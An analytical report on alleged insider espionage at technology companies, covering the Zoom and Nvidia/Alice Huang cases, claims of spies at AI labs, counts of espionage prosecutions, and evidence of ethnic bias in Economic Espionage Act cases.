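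Prosecutors also said that Jin gave the Chinese government users' names, email addresses and other information. Chinese authorities allegedly used such information to find people connected with the meetings, detain at least one who planned to speak, and pressure relatives in China.

Prosecutors charged Jin with conspiracy to commit interstate harassment and conspiracy to unlawfully transfer "means of identification", such as names and email addresses. Together the charges carry up to ten years in prison, and neither concerns trade secrets. Prosecutors didn't use the foreign-agent law that convicted Abouammo, probably because it applies to people who act as agents inside the United States, and Jin was working from China.

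Zoom was the unnamed company in the complaint. It said that it had dismissed Jin and put other employees on leave while it investigated. It also said that he had shared some user data with the Chinese authorities, but that this appeared to affect fewer than ten people outside China. In June 2020 the company had admitted closing activists' accounts after complaints from the Chinese government, so the public knew about the censorship within days. The public learned six months later that prosecutors blamed a particular insider. They alleged that the conspiracy had begun in January 2019, almost two years before they named him.

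In April 2023 prosecutors added several Chinese police officers and internet regulator officials to the case. Jin has not appeared in an American court, and it is unconfirmed whether he has responded to the charges. The case is not legally classed as espionage, but it meets the insider, recipient and charge criteria.

### How much weight an untested charge can bear

Complaints and indictments establish only probable cause, and both rest on the government's account. The investigator who swears a complaint can repeat what others reported and usually leaves out innocent explanations. Alfozan's trial date implies that formal charges have replaced the complaint, but that would add little to what the public knows about the evidence.

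Courts may reject any of these allegations, but some are more likely to survive than others. In the Ding trial, the evidence of what he copied held up well, but the evidence that he meant to help China did not. One trial proves little, though the difference makes sense because a login or a video has a date and can be checked, while a purpose has to be inferred from messages selected by one side's lawyers.

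On that basis, the allegation that Alfozan checked behind the television on 5 October deserves more confidence than the allegation that his reply of "100" committed him to anything. More of the messages might make that reply look like politeness to a persistent royal, or like something much worse. It isn't clear from the filings so far which is right.

Bail rulings settle even less. When Tse detained Alfozan in October, he was predicting whether a man backed by a foreign government's money would return to court. His November remark about the "spy story" described what prosecutors could show that day. It does not prevent them from adding an espionage charge, and a jury would never hear the remark.

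Jin's case may stay untried indefinitely, because American courts do not begin a criminal trial without the defendant and China does not extradite its own citizens. Nobody will cross-examine the investigators about who ordered him to close the meetings unless he travels to a country that will arrest him. He would have good reason to stay away even if he were innocent, so his absence isn't an admission of guilt.

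Zoom admitted the closures and the sharing of data, which supports part of the complaint independently of the investigators. Its statements are less useful for determining who was responsible, because the company faced questions about its own handling of Chinese demands and had an obvious interest in saying that one employee had broken its rules.

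## Nvidia and other claims that have led to no espionage charge

In the autumn of 2026, US officials speaking anonymously described Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as a spy. They said China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who is not related to her. Prosecutors have not set out any allegations against her in court papers, as they did against Xinjiang Jin over his conduct at Zoom. Jensen Huang lost his job and got it back 11 days later, and Congress has since questioned him under oath.

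Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and rented out computing power. As an executive at a customer, she would not normally count as an Nvidia insider. Jensen Huang had more access to Nvidia's secrets than almost anyone, but officials described him as the target of the operation. The affair therefore meets only the recipient test, because officials alleged that the information was meant for a foreign state.

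### From surveillance to reinstatement

US intelligence agencies monitored Alice Huang's communications for at least a year before this became public. They found that she was in contact with an American. Such agencies normally hide Americans' names in their reports, but officials later identified him as Jensen Huang through a procedure called unmasking, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Was Briefed on Alleged Chinese Intelligence Operation* (2026). They briefed President Donald Trump in about autumn 2025, and he took no action.

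*Alice Huang Had Ties to China's Intelligence Network*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw the drafting of a memo in March 2026 warning Trump that Alice Huang's intelligence connections might have compromised Jensen Huang.

The public learned of the surveillance on 29 October from *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, by Swan, Haberman and colleagues in The New York Times. A second Times report, reprinted by The Business Times as *China recruited exec at Singapore data centre firm to spy on Nvidia*, revealed the memo about a week later. According to that report, the ministry wanted to learn about American AI chips and perhaps get Nvidia to press for sales of its best chips to China. On 5 November the Republican leaders of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to answer questions in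 private.

On 8 November he told Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. The company announced an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. He resigned on 12 November, though Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) puts it a day earlier. By then the press had also reported an affair with an Nvidia executive who worked under him, so his resignation does not show that the directors believed the spying claim.

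Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the board would not reinstate Jensen Huang. Five days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, and Nvidia announced the decision on 23 November. The directors said that he had been candid with them and that information from government officials had satisfied them that his return posed no security risk. Trump, who had lobbied for him, said the Attorney General had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). That assurance did not cover Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reported that the board's inquiry into foreign targeting continues.

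### Was Alice Huang a spy?

An intelligence officer is on an agency's staff, while an asset is an outsider who gives the agency information or other help, sometimes unwittingly. Officials used both words about Alice Huang, as well as "recruited" and "in contact with", which mean different things. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke about her in public, but the positions of the FBI and the CIA come from unnamed people quoted in *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, a late-November Reuters report carried by Business Standard.

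| Who | Position on Alice Huang |
|---|---|
| People briefed on the surveillance (late October and early November) | She was an asset whom the ministry had recruited to report on Jensen Huang |
| Attorney General Blanche (12 November) | The Justice Department and the FBI director had reached no conclusion |
| FBI (late November) | The intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset |
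| CIA (late November) | The intelligence does not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or passed it on, but new evidence may emerge |
| Chinese government | The allegation is a smear |

Alice Huang's own answer is unknown, because Reuters could not reach her.

According to Business Standard, the agencies agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. The main fact is that she had contact with people associated with the Ministry of State Security. Some officials see this as a sign that she was cooperating with Beijing. The CIA assesses that she was in touch with the ministry because Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with it.

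Contact is weak evidence if most prominent Chinese businesspeople have it. An order from the ministry, a payment, or a report she had written about Nvidia would be much stronger. Swan and colleagues wrote that she was passing information to Beijing, but neither they nor later reporters identified any of it. The Wall Street Journal's sources said there was no "smoking-gun intelligence" that the ministry had given her the task.

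She had also posted intimate photographs of herself with Jensen Huang on the Chinese service WeChat, where her contacts could see them. Analysts told the Journal that the ministry would almost certainly have noticed her. This makes it more likely that the ministry approached her, but a woman on a secret assignment would have had good reason not to post the photographs.

The newspapers also differ about Rubio's memo. The Times reported that it cited intelligence that she was a spy, while the Journal reported that it did not definitively identify her as a spy with orders to collect information on the Nvidia chief. Both accounts could be accurate if officials quoted an intelligence report in the memo without endorsing it. The memo is classified, so outsiders cannot check.

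Doubts about the spying claim grew after the first reports, and politics may explain part of that, since Trump wanted Jensen Huang back. Rubio took no part in the president's conversations about the intelligence, and the National Security Council, which used to bring agencies together to debate such questions, held no cabinet-level meeting about Nvidia. But Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was also still unsure after a classified briefing what Alice Huang's relationship with the Chinese government was, according to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang may not be a China spy*. The article also cited a CNN report that some officials thought the allegations were "over-torqued".

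Some headlines went too far in the other direction. The New Republic's *DOJ Says Maybe She Wasn't a Spy* covered Blanche's press conference, where he said only that there were no conclusions about "who she is or is not". The FBI's later position is similarly limited, since intelligence that fails to show someone is an asset does not rule it out.

### Jensen Huang's answers

Jensen Huang testified to House committee leaders behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He said he had never given Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He also said he had not believed she was a spy and had never received a defensive briefing, the warning the government sometimes gives Americans when a foreign intelligence service is targeting them.

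Swan and colleagues had already reported that nobody briefed him, which independently supports the last point. Officials may have feared that a warning would reach Alice Huang and reveal the surveillance, but this is unconfirmed. Without a warning, he had less reason to be careful, which counts in his favour. IBTimes UK reported that some senior officials nevertheless came to doubt that he could have been unaware of her alleged role.

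Lawmakers from both parties were unimpressed with Huang. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" and said he most often answered that he did not recall or did not know, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted leaving his phone and other devices in a room with her. Huang said he had no reason to believe she had done anything with them. He had also regularly deleted messages, including some to and from Trump, and promised to keep them in future.

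Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. According to Meeks, Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang, while he was in China with Trump, for a job handling Nvidia's government relations there. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Meeks found it "incredible" that Jensen Huang had not mentioned this, and that Nvidia declined to comment. The job would have made Alice Huang an insider, which a spy would have wanted, but anyone with a career in the chip trade and a close friend running the company might have wanted it too.

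Jensen Huang's denial can cover only what he knowingly told her. He could not know what she remembered from conversations or whether she had opened his phone. Leaving devices unattended gave her an opportunity, but the reported evidence does not show that she used it. The deleted messages might have helped either side. These details come from lawmakers describing a private session. The lawmakers plan to release a transcript of Huang's testimony, which will allow a fairer reading.

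Much of the public hearing on 3 December was about chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Jensen Huang had increased profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He told the senators that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. In their reported remarks, the lawmakers named no Nvidia secret that had reached China through Alice Huang.

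### The separate inquiry into Megaspeed's chips

US authorities suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get around American restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. That would be an export offence whether or not Alice Huang had ever spoken to an intelligence officer. Whether she spied on Nvidia's chief executive is a separate question, which does not depend on whether her company obeyed the export rules.

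The Commerce Department opened its investigation in late 2024, after an official visiting a Malaysian data centre found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, which raised the suspicion that someone planned to send it elsewhere. In June 2025 department officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over. In November 2026 the two departments confirmed a criminal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Later that month the Commerce Department barred Megaspeed from buying advanced American technology without a licence.

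A Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of AI equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, Outlook India reported from trade records. Some of it arrived after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. The purchases do not prove smuggling, and neither American nor Singaporean investigators have publicly established that Megaspeed illegally sent chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Was Alice Huang Really a Chinese Spy?* notes that Chinese customers can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which does not automatically break the export rules.

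Jensen Huang told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He was speaking about Nvidia's chips in general, so he did not contradict his statement about Megaspeed.

Singapore's investigation was also about goods: since February 2025, police there had been looking into possible false declarations about servers that companies shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. On 24 June 2025 they interviewed Alice Huang and took her passport to keep her there for the inquiry. They returned it on 26 February 2026, after finding too little evidence that she had committed an offence, and she left the same day. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of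 offences* (2026) reports that they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning because they judged that she had played down her role in Megaspeed.

Singapore's home ministry said it had not been investigating her for espionage, so her departure without charge is not evidence for or against the claim that she was a spy. The warning is, however, a reason to be cautious about what she says. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

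Some officials think the chips matter more than the affair. One of Reuters' sources said the CIA's reporting dealt mainly with Alice Huang's part in diverting chips, so agencies may treat her role as fact although no court has examined it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it "doesn't matter to me whether she's a spy or not". That is a reasonable position on export policy, but whether she was a spy determines whether this case belongs in a count of spying cases.

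### Coxon's 90 per cent

Officials say they watched Alice Huang, but some claims about AI laboratories name nobody. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI, after three years working on AI model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said on Patrick Bet-David's podcast that China already had spies at both companies. When Bet-David asked how sure he was, Coxon replied "90%," according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

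Coxon gave two grounds for his claim: staff talked about the subject inside the companies, sometimes as a joke, and the companies did not run background checks on people working on what he compared to a superweapon. He did not name a suspect, describe an incident or cite any investigation, and he acknowledged that he was no expert in security procedures. When Bet-David brought up an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not think the man was a spy. He also said he did not want a witch hunt, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026).

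Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, replied on social media that the claim seemed very irresponsible, as UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告* reported from the South China Morning Post. A claim like Coxon's, which names nobody, can cast suspicion on many people and leave them unable to answer it. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States were from China, slightly more than the 37% who were American. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* wrote that almost 40% of the laboratories' employees were Chinese, which the figure does not show.

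Coxon could nevertheless be right. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 5,000 staff, and each has the same independent chance, *p*, of secretly working for China. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5,000, which reaches 90% when *p* is about one in 2,200. At that rate the laboratory would have two or three spies, though any particular employee would almost certainly not be one. If *p* is one in 50,000, the chance that the laboratory has a spy falls to about 10%.

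The answer depends almost entirely on *p*, which Coxon had no way to measure. Ping Li worked for the ministry for ten years while at Verizon and Infosys, so *p* is above zero for large technology companies, but one case cannot show by how much. Coxon's 90% is best read as an informed person's guess about how attractive and how poorly guarded the laboratories are, and it does not add a case to the list. The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, which became public soon afterwards, does not add one either, because his charge involves neither China nor espionage.

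Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more cautious claim in March 2025. He assumed that foreign intelligence agencies were targeting companies like his and had already had some success, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He was better placed than Coxon to know what Anthropic's security staff had found, but he was also asking the government for help and for strict limits on chip exports to China. He did not say whether the successes came from insiders or hackers, though he noted that a valuable secret may be only a few lines of code, which a person could memorise.

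Coxon wants compulsory background checks. He also expects a ban on Chinese citizens, which he said would be sad because they are his friends. Checks at hiring would have missed Ahmad Abouammo, who began dealing with the Saudi prince's aide after joining Twitter. A ban on Chinese citizens would not have stopped Li or Hanjuan Jin, both American citizens.

### Why a suspected case may never reach court

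Intelligence agencies do not bring criminal charges. The CIA reports to policymakers, who can use a report that is only probably right. The FBI also collects intelligence, but any charge it proposes goes to prosecutors, who need proof that would satisfy a jury. Officials can therefore sincerely believe that someone is a spy while accepting that they lack the evidence to prosecute.

Sometimes the alleged conduct is not a crime. No American law forbids a Chinese citizen from talking to her own country's intelligence service. If Alice Huang did pass on what she heard, prosecutors would need to identify a trade secret to charge her with economic espionage, and Jensen Huang's opinions about export policy are probably not one. The foreign-agent law would probably not apply to her either, because the public accounts place her mostly in Asia. It would also be hard to prove that she influenced him,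 because Nvidia had its own commercial reasons for wanting to sell to China and he had argued publicly for doing so.

The evidence may also be too secret to use, since much of what officials know about Alice Huang seems to come from intercepted communications. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary in place of a secret document if the defendant can still get a fair trial. If the judge finds the summary inadequate and the government will not release the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. Prosecutors who expect a dismissal may never file the charge.

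An agency can learn more by watching a suspect than by arresting her. Alice Huang was still under surveillance when Swan and colleagues published their report. Continued surveillance might have shown whom she answered to and what they wanted. An arrest would have cut off that information, though publicity has presumably cut off much of it anyway.

She is also out of reach. *Singapore says Alice Huang's passport seized in 2025* (Sharma, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that she now lives in China. Her absence does not fully explain the lack of an espionage charge, because prosecutors have charged absent suspects before, including Ali Alzabarah and Xinjiang Jin. But charging her would expose their evidence with little prospect of a trial.

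Governments can act without a conviction, as when Singapore barred Alice Huang from the country and the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed. Diplomatic and financial interests can also influence how governments respond. The president's reported worry about trade with China would have discouraged a public accusation whatever the evidence, but it is unclear how much it influenced his decision.

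These reasons, all of which would apply to a guilty person, explain why the lack of a charge does not clear Alice Huang. They are not evidence against her, because several would also apply to an innocent person, and treating secrecy as a sign of guilt would make the accusation impossible to disprove.

A case without a charge may also be unfinished. In August 2012 FBI agents secretly searched the Honolulu hotel room of Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, and found two notebooks containing classified information, including the names of CIA informants. They did not arrest him until January 2018. By then officials had spent years trying to explain how China had uncovered as many as 20 informants, according to The Washington Times' *Jerry Chun Shing Lee’s arrest sets off CIA, FBI debate*. Prosecutors first charged him only with possessing the notebooks. He pleaded guilty the following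 year to conspiring to give defence information to China. For more than five years after the search, Lee faced no public charge, as Alice Huang faces none now.

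## What the counts of cases show, by industry and by defendant

The best-known counts of espionage cases range from 77 to about 900, partly because some lists could include an accusation like the one against Alice Huang based on a news report, while others include only people charged under a particular law. None of these counts measures how often foreign states recruit people inside technology companies.

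### What the lists include

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to February 2023. The list excludes spying on American companies in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Among the incidents where the researchers could identify the actor and the aim, 54% were directed at commercial technology, 46% involved hacking, and 49% directly involved Chinese military or government employees.

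That 49% includes hacking that officials or security firms attributed to China without a trial, so it is not a share of proven state links. CSIS gives no figure for insiders. The incidents that did not involve hacking include bribery of officials, professors hiding Chinese funding, and a spy balloon.

The list also presents allegations as facts. Jizhong Chen is listed as having stolen Apple's secrets, although he pleaded not guilty and no verdict is known. Hao Zhang appears twice, for the 2015 charges and for his 2020 conviction. CSIS calls the list "more anecdotal than we would like", and its make-up has changed as it has grown. An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152 incidents, and private Chinese citizens made up 30% of the actors. They make up 41% in the longer list.

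Nicholas Eftimiades, the former intelligence official who criticised Google's handling of Linwei Ding, defines espionage more broadly. In *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (The Diplomat, 2018), he analysed 274 cases of Chinese espionage worldwide since 2000. He counted illegal exports and undeclared work for a foreign government as well as trade-secret theft and traditional spying. Illegal exports of military and dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) made up 54% of the American cases, and economic espionage made up 23.5%.

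Eftimiades judged that Chinese companies or individuals were acting only for commercial gain in about 60 of the 274 cases. He linked most of the rest to state-owned companies, the military or the intelligence services, but his test was looser than a court's. For example, he assumed that the Chinese military was the customer if someone was illegally shipping a weapon system to China. A judge like Ruben Castillo, who acquitted Hanjuan Jin of espionage, would have wanted evidence of what the accused knew.

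Eftimiades's collection had grown to 855 cases by February 2025, according to Cooper's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025), and to about 900 by April, according to SpyCast's *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases* (2025). He may have added older cases as he found them, so the growth does not show that spying more than tripled in seven years. Cooper describes the cases as taking place on American soil, while the first 274 were worldwide.

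Andrew Chongseh Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, to study 276 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) draws on court filings and Justice Department press releases. Only 31 of the defendants (11%) faced a charge of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state. Prosecutors alleged that 46% of the defendants stole for people or organisations in China and 42% for American ones. Only 3% of the cases concerned secrets from universities or government research institutions, so nearly all the victims were companies.

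In August 2020 the Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade-secret theft cases had some link to China (Fang and Li, 2021, *Red Scare?*). The 80% figure applies to a very small group, about 25 people in 24 years if it holds for Kim's 31 defendants. MIT Technology Review shortened it to "80% of its prosecutions", which makes the group sound much larger.

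The same magazine built a database of the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched in November 2018. Its reporters had to assemble the list from official announcements and court records because the Justice Department had never defined what made a case part of the initiative. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases, of which 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese appointments or funding. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, but many defendants were awaiting trial or out of reach abroad, so that share is a poor measure of the strength of the cases.

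*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, by the economists Kao and Tadepalli (2025), combines court databases, press releases, news reports and several earlier lists, including the CSIS survey. Kao and Tadepalli found 164 attempts by hackers and insiders to steal secrets from American companies for foreign beneficiaries between 1995 and 2024. In 126 of them, the information reached its intended recipient. They attributed 129 of the 164 attempts (79%) to China, but "China" here includes private companies.

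Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee, does not fit the criteria for any of these lists. CSIS, Eftimiades and MIT Technology Review count only cases connected to China, and Kim counts only Economic Espionage Act charges, which Abouammo did not face. Kao and Tadepalli leave out cases in which only customer information was stolen, because such information matters less to a company's competitive position.

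### From telecoms and software to chips

Semiconductors account for the most cases in both lists that allow a count by industry. The CSIS columns below come from sorting its published entries by industry, leaving out hacking incidents and repeats. A few entries could go in more than one row.

| Industry | CSIS, 2001–2011 | CSIS, 2012 to early 2023 | Kao and Tadepalli, 1995–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
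| Chips | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Telecoms | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Software | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cars | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aviation and space | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Social media | 0 | 0 | Left out if only user data was stolen |

The last column includes hacking and beneficiaries other than China, and it classifies each theft by the victim's main business. The 28 CSIS entries in the table are one in eight of the incidents on the CSIS list, which mostly covers hacking, military secrets, political influence and thefts from other industries.

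Chip cases outnumbered software cases after 2011. The first three car cases concerned General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Metaldyne, while the last two concerned Apple. These numbers are so small that one FBI investigation could shift them, and the cases are usually dated by arrest or charge rather than by the theft. Still, the rise in chip cases fits China's drive to make its own chips, which also lay behind the Fujian Jinhua case.

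The survey lists no AI company in its non-hacking entries, partly because it ends a year before prosecutors charged Ding.

In Kao and Tadepalli's data, plastics makers had six incidents, paint makers five and software companies three. A paint formula can stay valuable for years and is easy to carry. Kao and Tadepalli note that the industries in their data tend to depend on specialised knowledge and on keeping it secret. These industries are also nearly twice as likely as the average industry to make dual-use products (88% against 47%).

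The economists also compared companies that had lost secrets with others in the same industry, and found that the victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Companies that had stopped the theft in time showed no such fall, which makes it more likely that theft caused the other companies' losses. But the public cases may be unusually serious, and a 40% fall is surprising for large companies with many products.

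The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think theft does less harm where companies replace their technology quickly. AI laboratories replace theirs quickly, so a stolen training method may lose its value in months. Kao and Tadepalli's data include too few AI cases to test the idea, and the idea would not apply to stolen conversations about a company's dealings with governments.

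The lists also don't help much in comparing hackers with insiders. CSIS calls hacking China's preferred method, while *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) calls insiders the most damaging. Both could be right, since one claim is about frequency and the other about harm. The lists probably undercount insiders more, because a security firm's report can make a hacking campaign public, while an insider case usually becomes public only through an arrest.

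### Why investigations and convictions do not make a success rate

The FBI's figures are much larger than the counts in any of these lists. In February 2020 its director, Christopher Wray, cited about 1,000 investigations into attempted Chinese theft of American technology. In June he cited more than 2,000 investigations that "link back to the Chinese government". Lewis's *Criminalizing China* describes this as a marked increase, but the second figure is broader and could include cases of harassment of dissidents and political influence. In July Wray said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours.

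In January 2022 he gave a slightly slower pace, about one new case every 12 hours, with over 2,000 investigations focused on theft of information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). The total was still about 2,000 in 2023. At one new case every 12 hours, the FBI would open about 730 a year. If the number of open cases stayed near 2,000, an average investigation would last a little under three years.

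Prosecutors charged an average of 16 people a year under the Economic Espionage Act during the first three years of the Trump administration, according to Kim. The 16 and the 730 count different things, so dividing one by the other, which gives about 2%, does not produce a success rate or show that nearly all the suspects are innocent.

The count of 16 includes people accused of stealing for American rivals, whom a China investigation would not cover. It omits people charged under other laws, such as Ping Li at Verizon. One investigation can produce several defendants or none, and a charge filed this year may come from an investigation opened five years ago. The FBI can also open an investigation on much less evidence than it needs for an arrest, which means many investigations probably end without a charge.

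Counterintelligence agents may also succeed without a conviction, for example by warning a company or persuading a suspect to cooperate. Wray's figures also do not show how many of the 2,000 investigations concerned technology companies. Calculating a success rate would require following one group of investigations from opening to closing, and the FBI has not published figures of that kind.

FBI staffing can also affect the number of cases. In October 2026 the press reported that the FBI had left counterintelligence posts unfilled. The bureau denied this, and the number of vacancies is unconfirmed. With fewer agents, the FBI would probably open fewer cases and bring fewer people to court, even if spying increased.

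### The dispute over ethnic bias

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act partly out of concern about France. According to Kim, people with Chinese names made up 16% of defendants under the Act up to 2008 and have been the majority since 2009. He inferred ethnicity from names because court files rarely record it.

| Defendants charged, 1996–2020 | Chinese names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| No conviction, or only for false statements and similar offences | 25% | 11% |
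| Average sentence | 27 months | 12 months |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 22% | 62% |
| Denied bail | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Justice Department issued a press release | 83% | 51% |

The share of Chinese defendants may have risen because China's government and companies were responsible for more of the thefts, so the rise alone is not evidence of bias. The difference in outcomes is harder to explain that way, because if prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, cases should fail at similar rates whatever the defendants' names.

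Fang and Li applied this reasoning in a formal test on 253 cases brought up to June 2021. Defendants with Chinese names were more likely to win a dismissal or an acquittal, and courts found them guilty on fewer counts even though their indictments were harsher. The result held when Fang and Li dropped the cases they had found only through press releases. The share prices of alleged victims also reacted less when the defendant was of Chinese descent, which suggests investors thought those thefts mattered less.

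Fang and Li's test should compare borderline cases, which prosecutors only just decided to bring, but they had to either guess which cases were borderline or rely on a theoretical model to justify using average outcomes instead. Evidence located in China may also be harder to obtain. The difficulty of proving a state's role explains less, because 89% of Kim's defendants faced only theft charges.

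Kim's estimates of innocence should also be read with care. Kim writes that defendants with Asian names were "more than twice as likely to be falsely accused", but acknowledges that people can escape conviction for reasons other than innocence. The paper classes 31% of the American citizens of Chinese descent as possibly innocent, but that group had only about 50 people, so the figure represents at most about 16 of them. Kim also could not adjust the sentences for the value of the secrets. Judges can increase a sentencing range when a theft would benefit a foreign government, as Castillo did in Jin's case, and that would affect defendants linked to China more often.

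Of 249 defendants released on bail, only one, a Chinese citizen, fled, while 25 other Chinese citizens stayed. The number is low partly because judges kept some of the defendants most likely to flee in jail, but it still gives little support for treating ties to China as a sign that a defendant will flee. Weibao Wang, the Apple engineer who flew to Guangzhou, left years before prosecutors charged him, so he did not flee while on bail.

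Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), a study of a smaller sample, offers two explanations for weak cases. Prosecutors who fear that a suspect will flee may file charges before they have finished investigating, and unconscious bias may lead them to read ambiguous evidence as proof when the suspect is Asian. The article cites Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist whom the FBI arrested in 2015 for allegedly sending China the design of a secret device. The drawings he had sent were of a different device and were already public, and prosecutors dropped the case.

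The department's publicity also distorts the lists that researchers build from it. Kim's court files contain 137 defendants with Western names and 104 with Chinese names. At the rates in the table, someone counting only the defendants in press releases would find more Chinese names (about 86) than Western ones (about 70). CSIS and Eftimiades set out to count Chinese cases, so this does not affect their shares, but it could inflate the 79% that Kao and Tadepalli attribute to China.

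The Justice Department has denied discriminating. When asked in late 2015 about the dropped cases against Xi and Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, it said it had received assurances that race, ethnicity and national origin "played no role". Defenders of the prosecutions say that Chinese officials and companies deliberately approach people of Chinese descent.

In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A month later Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative. He said his review had found no sign that bias drove any decision, but that grouping the cases by country had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. The department replaced the initiative with a strategy that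 covered several hostile states and kept a focus on Chinese espionage.

Olsen's answer addressed prosecutors' motives, not the results that the statistics measure. Prosecutors could honestly believe they treated everyone alike and still accept weaker evidence against Chinese suspects. Judging by the available numbers, this seems more likely than not, though it does not mean that any particular defendant was innocent.

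Kao and Tadepalli also looked for bias among employers. Five years after a theft, the number of Asian scientists at the victim companies had fallen by about 50% and the number of other scientists by about 30%. They think the difference arose because Asian scientists had better job offers elsewhere, since employees' reviews did not rate the companies as less inclusive. Reviews are an indirect measure of how managers hire and dismiss people, so discrimination remains possible.

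CSIS argues that nationality helps predict espionage but ethnicity does not, because Chinese citizens may plan to return home or have relatives there whom officials can threaten. Data from the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, partly support this. Cato identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, for any country or company. Of the 276 who spied for China, 62% were born there and 24% were born in the United States.

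According to the Cato Institute, the yearly chance that a resident born in China would become one of the identified spies was about one in 404,000. Engineers at AI laboratories have access to more valuable secrets than most residents, and some spies are never identified. But even if the true rate among China-born engineers at these laboratories were a hundred times higher, the yearly chance for any one of them would be only about one in 4,000.

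## How cases were discovered and how long they took to become public

The Cato Institute's estimate of how rarely Chinese-born residents spy counts only people identified as spies, and identification can take years. In the 17 charged cases below, the disclosure gap (the time from the first alleged act to the first public account of it) ranged from 15 days to almost 12 years, with a median of about two years.

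### Seventeen cases and their dates

The first date in each row is the earliest alleged attempt to take, record, offer or pass on information. It leaves out preparations, such as the 2006 notes about moving Avago's technology to China.

| Case | First alleged act | Discovery | Arrest or charge | First public account | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | About 28 Sep 2026 | 30 Sep 2026 | 9 Oct 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 days | Trial due Jan 2027 |
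| Jizhong Chen, Apple | 11 Jan 2019 | 11 Jan 2019 | Jan 2019 | Late Jan 2019 | Under 3 weeks | No known verdict |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | 28 Apr 2018 | 30 Apr 2018 | 7 Jul 2018 | Jul 2018 | About 10 weeks | Guilty plea, Aug 2022 |
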